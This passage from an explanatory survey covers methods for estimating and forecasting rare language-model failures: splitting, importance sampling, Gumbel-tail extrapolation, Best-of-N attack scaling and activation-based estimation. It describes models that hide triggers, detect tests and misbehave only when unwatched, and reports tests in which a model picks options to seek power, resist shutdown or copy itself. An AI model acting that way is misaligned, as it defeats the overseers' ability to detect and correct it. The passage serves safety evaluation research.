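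| How the method formed groups | Runs that found no toxic story | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity score of the text so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By the model's activations early on, then by toxicity score | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Naive sampling with the same budget would find no failures in about 84% of runs. The toxicity score alone does poorly because the first few words of a story rarely indicate how it will end. The activations seem to contain earlier hints, but even the best grouping only halved the number of stories needed, far less than the ideal reduction given by the splitting formula.

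Liu and colleagues report that the best versions landed within 1 to 4% of the true rate on average, but the true rate isn't known that precisely. Their reference figure comes from 13 toxic stories among about a million, and its 95% interval, 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000, covers the estimates from nearly every method in the comparison. The spread between runs is better evidence, and it was larger than the estimate itself, so one run of this size gives little more than an order of magnitude.

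They also compared weighted ensemble sampling with the steered proposal of Angell and colleagues on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 answers per method. For disinformation requests, the weighted ensemble estimate came within 14% of the reference rate, while the steered estimate was 31% too low. But the steered model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the unaltered model. A proposal that fails no more often than the original can't reduce the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate, so the worse result may be due more to how steering was set up in this comparison than to steering in general.

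Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which made failures about seven times as common, and recalculated the rate from the stories they already had. Estimates from the versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used activations were off by no more than about 2%. The steered proposal's estimate was 58% too low because it had concentrated on stories that were toxic by the old definition. Developers revise their rules, so it is useful to be able to recalculate a rate without new sampling.

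### Splitting over prompts

RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, applies splitting to the prompt. It turns a list of 200 random numbers into a 40-token string and measures the length of the target model's reply. A reply of 20,000 tokens counts as a failure, since runaway replies waste computing time.

The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that drew the longest replies. It makes small random changes to the numbers underlying those prompts, and accepts a change only if the new reply is at least as long as the shortest of the 100 replies. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it keeps the 100 with the longest replies and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the replies reach 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the minimum length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, after which about a third of the replies reached 20,000.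 The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, and naive sampling with that many queries would have found about one reply of 20,000 tokens or more.

GPT-5.4 gave a runaway reply to 1.3% of the random prompts. Among ten open models tested on the same prompts, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their settings against naive sampling, and their average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from naive sampling. They make no claims about accuracy for much rarer events.

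Eshra and colleagues warn that none of these figures measures how often models fail in actual use. Hardly anyone would type such prompts, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. The result also depends on which small model translates the numbers into tokens. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the failure rate was 54.5% with one translator and 0.9% with another. Estimating the failure rate in actual use would require splitting over realistic requests, and nobody knows how to compute how likely such requests are.

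### Access, progress and failures out of reach

Importance sampling over answers requires the model's token probabilities, and steering also requires access to its activations. Developers have this access to their own models, but outsiders who test a commercial model through its public interface often don't. Splitting requires less access. Weighted ensemble sampling can run on a judge's score alone if the interface lets a tester continue a partial answer, and RareTrap needs only the replies.

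Dorman and colleagues avoid the problem with a different proposal, which multiplies the model's own probability of a text by a factor that grows with some score of the text, such as how hard it is to read. The model's probability then cancels out of the weights, which depend only on the score. To sample from this proposal, they cut a text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and keep or discard the new version according to its score. On a small story-writing model, they measured frequencies orders of magnitude below what naive sampling could reach with the same number of tokens. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the lowest estimates by almost their full value, so those are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

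Their method and both forms of splitting depend on a score that rises gradually as a failure gets closer. Length, readability and toxicity can be scored this way, but many of the failures that matter most can't. For example, an agent either deletes the database or leaves it alone. Suppose that splitting works smoothly down to a probability of 1 in 100 and that the last step then has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 attempts at that step, there is a 37% chance that none reaches the failure, which would make the estimate zero. Adding milestones helps only if one can be placed between the last milestone and the failure. Activations may contain signs of an approaching failure that the text doesn't, and researchers have tried splitting on them.

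Failures that depend on a trigger are harder to measure. If a model behaves dangerously only when it sees a particular phrase, or only when the context suggests that nobody is watching, then a partial answer to an ordinary request doesn't show that the search is getting closer to the failure, and removing the refusal direction may have no effect on the behaviour. The proposal distribution will keep producing refusals and ordinary unsafe answers, and the estimate will look precise even though it misses the triggered failure.

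The only general protection is to mix in ordinary samples, as Kim and colleagues do, but ruling out rare failures this way takes many samples, just as it does in naive sampling. If 100 of 1,000 draws come from the original model, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 100 on the rate of any kind of failure that never appeared. Drawing all 1,000 from the original model would have given a bound of about 3 in 1,000. Using a proposal therefore gives a more precise estimate for the failures it can provoke but a looser upper bound on all the others.

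## Forecasting failures at larger scale from the worst test cases

Measuring exactly how often a model fails on each of 1,000 test requests doesn't directly measure how often it fails on other requests. A popular service will receive some that are far riskier than the worst of those 1,000. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how risky these will be from how quickly risk rises among the worst test cases.

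The method replaces each pass or fail with an elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces an unsafe answer. In a test that samples one answer per request, a request that fails one time in 2,000 usually passes, just like one that fails one time in a billion. Elicitation probabilities distinguish the two, so a tester can see risk rising even if no test answer is unsafe.

### Extending the line

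Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test requests have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. To continue this pattern to rarer requests, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$, from −2.63 at $p = 10^{-6}$ to −2.22 at $10^{-4}$ and 0.37 at 0.5. It has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

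Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. The method, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope $a$ is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores. To find $\psi_n$, the score that 1 request in $n$ exceeds, set the share to $1/n$ and solve:

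$$-\ln n = a\,\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The paper prints $\ln n - b$ here, which is a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, restate the formula with the plus sign. Converting the score back into a probability $p_n$ gives

$$-\ln p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

So $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold, whatever the base of the logarithm. In the example, $-\log_{10} p$ falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and is forecast to lose a third of its remaining value at each further step.

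| Share of requests | $-\log_{10} p$ | Elicitation probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from the test, and the others are forecasts. Here $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ is about −19.5. With the sign as printed, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 99.6%.

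### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use $p_n$ as their forecast of the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ requests. In the example, $p_n$ is 1.7% for 100,000 requests.

The line can also be used in the other direction, starting from a threshold for the elicitation probability, to forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of requests above that threshold. In the example, about 1 request in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%, and 1 in 2.4 billion above 50%.

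The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unsafe output when each request gets one answer. To forecast it, they draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary requests and the line for requests too rare to appear in the test. If the line in the example held for every request, the average elicitation probability would be about 1.3 in a million. A service answering 100,000 requests would have a 12% chance of at least one unsafe output, although even the worst request would produce one only about 1.7% of the time. About half of the expected failures would come from requests rarer than 1 in 22,000, and a test of 1,000 requests would probably include none of them.

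### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests. Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so the researchers wrote one sentence containing a key fact about each subject and computed the probability that a model would reply with exactly that sentence. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before their safety training.

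They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For comparison, they also forecast with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
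|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, with average errors below 0.02. Increasing the test from 100 requests to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

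The line underestimated in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue for scoring underestimates and overestimates differently, because an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or unnecessary checks. By that standard, the line's advantage is larger than when judged by average error.

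A model can state the same harmful fact in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The error was 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3, when they assumed that the worst request in the test would also be the worst in use. This was an easier task, because the forecasts went no further than 10,000 requests and 100 samples can't measure a probability below 1%.

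The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed the probability above one half. In those cases the errors were larger and the gap was narrower, 0.14 against 0.18. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to how it acts as an agent.

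None of these forecasts extended beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. A service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day gets 2.5 million times as many as a test of 1,000 requests, but the forecast only has to cover requests like those in the test. If 1 message in 10,000 is on a dangerous subject, the invented share used earlier, the service would receive 250,000 such requests a day, 250 times the size of the test. A year's worth would be about 90,000 times its size, well beyond what the experiments checked.

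### Why the tail might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. Its central theorem is that the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three kinds of distribution. These are the Gumbel distribution when large values become rarer roughly exponentially, the Fréchet when they become rarer more slowly, and the reverse Weibull when there is a maximum possible value.

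For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the share above a high score is

$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

because $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$ is almost equal to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with $a = -1/\beta$ and $b = \mu/\beta$.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three distributions applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, in which a language model's average error falls as a power of the computation spent. Choosing the riskiest of $n$ requests is also a kind of search, so $-\ln p$ might fall as a power of $n$. The analogy is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it holds. Better evidence is that the highest scores in their experiments often, though not always, lay close to a line.

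A straight line also implies that, with enough requests, the worst elicitation probability will approach 100%. If nothing a user could type would push a model above 5%, the forecast would eventually be much too high. Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of such a ceiling in real conversations for three measures, including the toxicity of the text, but the errors varied too much with test size for them to confirm it.

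### Where the forecast goes wrong

The forecast depends entirely on only ten points. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how large the errors would be even if the tail were perfectly straight. For a test of 44 requests and a forecast for 891, the typical error is equivalent to getting the number of requests wrong by a factor of 25. An error of that size would turn the 1.7% in the example into anything from 0.07% to 10%. The forecasts also tend to be too high, matching on average what would be expected from 2.7 times as many requests. That may help explain why only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

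Sampling noise pushes forecasts up too. Suppose all 1,000 test requests have an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tester samples 100 answers to each. The request with the most failures will probably appear to fail 5% or 6% of the time, and a tester who extends a line through the top ten will forecast riskier requests that don't exist. A judge's false positives have the same effect, because the requests with the most false positives are the most likely to end up in the top ten.

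The most dangerous error is forecasting too little risk because the test doesn't contain a kind of request that causes failures. Model B in the earlier example always fails on 1 request in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none of these. The line would then be fitted only to the other requests and would forecast a low risk for 90,000 new ones, even though about nine of them would fail every time. A better curve would not help. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common requests carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common ones can predict the rest.

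They found forecasts that were too low on real prompts, which no attacker had designed to defeat the forecast. From a public collection of chatbot conversations, they took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some scale for each of the eleven open models they tried. At the scale where each model's forecast did worst, the actual worst probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These figures overstate the typical error because they come from the worst scale for each model, and the tests were smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used.

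Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. Small differences can matter a great deal, because a few unusual requests per million can determine the worst case while barely changing the overall mix. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two distributions are almost identical by standard measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount at a large enough scale. Drawing test requests from recent traffic, as deployment simulation does, narrows the gap for ordinary users but not for attackers who adapt their requests to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line to real traffic after release, which would include such changes in the forecast once they appear.

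Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They randomly split a set of requests into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast failures in the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts broke the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error about threefold. Training on a risk score can also make the score less informative, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. The trained models they checked for this did not leak it in thousands of longer replies.

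### Forecasting without a line

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen requests without assuming any shape for the tail. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test requests whose elicitation probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 99.9% of test requests are at or below 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests is above 1%. Angell and colleagues applied this to 7,725 reworded harmful requests, using 30% of them to forecast the rest, and the predictions were close to the results. The split was random, so nearly every original request must have had rewordings on both sides, which makes the test easier than forecasting for requests on new subjects.

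This approach can't extrapolate. If no test request exceeded $\tau$, then $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new requests. It suits deployments not much larger than the test. The straight line gives a guess for larger deployments but requires a stronger assumption. The two methods could be combined by using Angell and colleagues' importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for harmful answers in general, which Jones and colleagues' method could then use in place of the probability of one fixed sentence.

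### Many attempts at the same request

Risk also grows when someone repeats the same request. Hughes and colleagues (2024), who developed the Best-of-N attack, found that the average success rate across a set of harmful requests rose predictably with the number of attempts. Its negative logarithm fell as a power of that number, so a tester could forecast the success rate after thousands of attempts from the results of fewer attempts.

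This is surprising, because for any single request the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slower decline to the mix of requests. In a set with equal numbers of requests at elicitation probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, on average 19% succeed within 10 attempts, 43% within 100, 68% within 1,000 and 91% within 10,000. The chance of failure on each request falls quickly once the number of attempts is large enough for it, but the hardest requests need many more attempts and slow the average. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when the set contains enough requests with probabilities near zero, in a particular proportion. Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law, because every request in the set succeeded within the attempts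 allowed.

The shape of the law is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success over repeated attempts does not follow a clean power law, which would make long extrapolations less reliable.

Even if both patterns hold, neither can replace the other, because the growth of success with repeated attempts depends on the requests a model resists best, while Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on those it resists worst. A developer could make the model almost never comply with the requests it already resists best, which would slow a persistent attacker's progress through the set without changing the worst-query risk.

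## Estimating a failure probability without finding a failure

The methods described so far all need failures, or requests and answers that come close to them, so they can miss a model that behaves perfectly until it detects a rare condition.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that works out what year it is whenever it receives an input. Before 2032 it does what its users want, and from 2032 on it does something completely different. A tester could change the dates on newspaper articles to imitate 2032, but an intelligent model would probably notice other details that didn't fit.

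The Alignment Research Center, where Jacob Hilton works, proposes estimating the chance of failure from the network's internal structure. In Hilton's example, the tester doesn't know who will be president in 2032, so they fill in the name at random, along with other details that might give the test away. Hardly any of the resulting documents are convincing. But suppose someone studying the network finds three neurons, the simple units it is built from, that each respond to one of these details. They also find that the model switches behaviour only when all three fire. If each neuron fires for 1 document in 1,000, independently of the others, all three fire together for one in a billion. The tester can measure each neuron's rate to within 10% from 100,000 documents, without ever seeing all three fire together.

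The Alignment Research Center gives a larger example. A catastrophe detector, meaning a program that judges whether an action would cause large-scale harm, checks the actions that an AI engineering assistant suggests. It turns each action into a list of numbers and raises an alarm only if the list is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose that for each direction analysts can find a feature, or pattern in the model's activations, that pushes the action that way, and that each feature is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

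$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

Nobody could confirm this figure by sampling, but 10,000 inputs are enough to measure all 20 rates to within about 10%.

The centre wants to find models whose failure probability is much higher than a reassuring figure like $10^{-40}$. A deceptive model that almost always recognises a test will presumably still miss one occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion tests, and misbehave. That is too rare for red-teamers to see, but far more often than a harmless model would fail, so an estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still be accurate enough to distinguish the two.

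### When features are active together

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the features are independent. Suppose the 20 features are usually independent, but on one input in a million each has a separate 1/2 chance of being active. The overall rate of each feature barely changes, so the tester still measures 1 in 100 and calculates $10^{-40}$. The true chance that all 20 are active is at least $10^{-6} \times (1/2)^{20}$, or about $10^{-12}$, roughly $10^{28}$ times higher.

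In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, who worked at the centre until January 2025, gives an example in which features are linked by something outside the model. A model behaves catastrophically when it reads a prompt that is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three appearing together would be $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or 8 in a trillion. If the same two prompts had all three properties, it would be about 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Whether unkind prompts also tend to be untrue depends on the people who write them, so studying the network may not reveal it.

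Independence can also fail inside the network. The centre's general method describes the activations at one layer by a probability distribution, for example a bell curve with a given average and spread in each direction. It then calculates the distribution at the next layer, and so on up to the detector's output. Suppose one layer applies a complicated scrambling rule that gives "yes" for half of all inputs, and the next layer applies the same rule again and checks that the two answers match. The answers always match, but a method that can't capture the rule treats them as separate coin flips and estimates that they match half the time.

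Describing all the layers together would fix this example, but many combinations of activations can't occur for any real input. If the description includes impossible combinations, its estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own consistency, because the check always passes on real inputs but sometimes fails in the description. If the description includes only possible combinations, it corresponds to some set of real inputs, and its failure probability is above zero only if that set contains a failing input, which someone would have had to find.

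For these reasons, the centre considers the layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed. It suggests calculating instead with summary figures such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any real distribution match them.

### A test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this kind of estimate with importance sampling on three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. These models compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and at temperature 0 they output the token with the highest logit. The "failure" was that the model output a particular harmless token.

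The inputs were random strings in eight fixed forms, such as English words drawn by frequency, hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals. Software drew every token independently, so the probability of each input was easy to compute, unlike that of real users' requests. For each form and model, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. At the highest of these rates, naive sampling would produce 0.7 failures on average.

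The two importance sampling methods change the inputs so that the target token comes out on top more often. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients, which measure how much a small change at each input position would raise the target's score, to make helpful tokens more likely. It treats each position separately, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no token is helpful by itself.

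Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input. If $P(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $M(x)$ the target's score on it, the proposal is

$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\, e^{M(x)/T}$$

where the constant $T$ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. To sample from this, the method starts with a random input, repeatedly suggests replacing one token, and accepts or rejects each change so that in the long run it visits inputs in proportion to $Q$. Wu and Hilton adapted the step that suggests changes from a program that searches for jailbreaks.

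### Recombining halves of the evidence

Wu and Hilton call the alternative activation extrapolation. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations, and calculates how often that distribution would give the target token. A simple version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works on the 512 activations from which the model computes its final scores:

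1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations each time.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting, rescaling and mixing the 512 numbers until each has the same spread and none is correlated with another.
3. Find the direction of the smallest departure from the average that would make the model output the target token.
4. Split each set of activations into $a$, the part along that direction, and $b$, everything else.
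5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones, and take the share that would produce the target:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ gives the target token}\}$$

Suppose the target comes out only when both parts are unusual, and each is independently unusual enough 1 time in 10,000, so the true rate is $10^{-8}$. Among 65,536 samples, about 6.6 have a suitable $a$ and 6.6 have a suitable $b$, but probably no sample has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 43 hits among 4.3 billion artificial samples, which is $10^{-8}$. The computer doesn't need to check each pair, because for each $b$, the values of $a$ that give the target form a single interval. It can sort the $a$ values once and look up how many fall inside each interval.

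When the failure is split evenly between $a$ and $b$, QLD needs roughly $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples where naive sampling needs $1/p$. If the failure depends on $a$ alone, there is no gain. The method also assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. If both parts become extreme on the same strange inputs, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite ones, their correlation can be zero even though the size of one predicts the size of the other.

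### Which method won

The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale. An error of 5 means the estimate was typically about five times too high or too low. Naive sampling would nearly always return zero, so the table replaces it with the best single guess for all the target tokens.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
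|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat naive sampling, though the bell-curve method barely did. By Wu and Hilton's main measure, QLD beat both importance sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input form. ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. With many more samples, QLD improved but leveled off at a result still worse than importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting it.

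The comparison favoured importance sampling in two ways. Importance sampling needs a separate set of runs for each target token, whereas QLD uses the same 65,000 runs for all 256, so QLD takes far less compute when a tester has many behaviours to check. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates, partly because many estimates were zero. Such a formula can correct an estimate of zero, but nobody could fit one without already knowing the rates.

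The importance sampling methods tested in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* were simple. The paper notes that more advanced sampling methods might have done even better, and that the team didn't try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

Interest in estimating a failure probability without finding a failure comes from cases where no search can succeed. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, so importance sampling estimates its probability as zero. But someone who knows the model is computing a hash can treat the output as random and estimate the probability as $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. A model could hide a trigger for unsafe behavior in the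 same way.

The experiment is far from such cases. It doesn't cover realistic prompts or answers longer than one token, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest that failure could be defined much more broadly. For example, "the model writes buggy code" becomes a precise event if it means that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". None of their methods has been tried on an event like that.

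### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models, inputs and true rates to test a method that applies splitting to activations. Activations are easier to search than text because they can change by any small amount, whereas replacing a word is a jump. The method whitens the activations and fits a distribution that makes extreme values more common than a bell curve does. In tuning, versions with a bell curve had about five times the error. The method then draws a population of activations and scores each one by how far the target token's score is below the highest score of any other token.

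From there, the method works like RareTrap, but it copies and changes activations instead of prompts, and it stops once the target token is the model's most likely output. The fitted distribution guides the changes, so the activations tend to stay near typical ones. The method rarely gives an estimate of zero, unlike importance sampling on text, which often found no input that produced the rarest tokens.

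This method replaces QLD's assumption with others. The fitted distribution treats the whitened activations as independent, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal inputs, to errors in the distribution's tails. The search may also reach activations that no text could produce, as can happen with QLD.

### The penalty decides the ranking

To compare the methods without adjusting estimates of zero, Parulekar and Liu also needed a new way to score errors. Wu and Hilton's main measure, for a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, is

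$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. It is larger for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. For example, it is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Parulekar and Liu replace it with a family of measures:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\left|\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt\right|$$

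The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite when the estimate is zero, and the factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the true rate is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the formula gives about 3 whether the estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, it becomes Wu and Hilton's measure.

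With $\alpha$ at 1.5, activation splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha$ at 2, QLD's estimates were less accurate than activation splitting's, but QLD scored better because its estimates were usually too high and the measure penalizes overestimates only lightly. Importance sampling did worse than in Wu and Hilton's comparison, which suggests that the fitted adjustment accounted for part of its lead there.

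A developer who worries more about underestimates might prefer QLD, but a tendency to overestimate is useful only if the errors are modest and consistent. A method that always estimated 100% would never underestimate, yet it would be useless. QLD's overestimates grew as the tokens got rarer, and a developer would rely on the method most for rare tokens.

Some of the measured error comes from uncertainty in the "true" rates. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the estimate of the "true" rate is uncertain by nearly 50%. This uncertainty is small compared with the methods' errors, which ranged from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000 for a typical token, but it matters when comparing methods on the rarest tokens.

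### Can structure always match sampling?

These results showed activation methods competing with sampling only on a small, hand-picked problem. The centre hopes for something broader, a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture that a method that reasons from a network's internal structure can match or beat any other estimation procedure, provided it also has a record of how training produced the network. The idea is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. If the conjecture holds, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths, without having them play.

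Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, as a network has before training, and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. An MLP alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights and applying a simple function to each result. Their algorithm, cumulant propagation, starts with the averages and correlations of the input, along with figures that measure departures from a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes them. It does this without running any inputs through the network. This resembles the centre's earlier idea of tracking summary figures.

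For wide enough networks of fixed depth, and small enough target errors, the algorithm provably matches the accuracy of sampling while reducing computation by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with networks of width 256 and equal computation for both methods, its squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and around 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

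They also tested rare events by estimating how often an output of a four-layer network would exceed a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm had an error under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, which are 100 times too small for that many samples to detect. Naive sampling would need more than 6 million samples to be as accurate. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small for 5,695 samples to detect.

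A random network can't contain a hidden trigger that someone trained into it, and the calculation is accurate because the network is random. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only before training. For trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a part that training has shaped and a part that is still effectively random, but they leave this to future work. Language models also have components that MLPs lack, and their input is text, whose distribution is known only through examples. Wu and Hilton's tests used trained language models, but covered only the last step of the computation and a single token of output. No one has yet followed a rare event through a whole trained network.

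The Alignment Research Center is still working on the simpler case of random MLPs, and has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for them.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi doubts that the problem can be solved for the models that matter. Suppose ChatGPT is given ten random words from an English dictionary, and we want to know the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A vast number of unlikely stories could lead to that ending, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds. A method that does worse than importance sampling on single tokens is a poor start on a problem this hard, and Matolcsi describes the 2024 experiment as a negative result for the centre.

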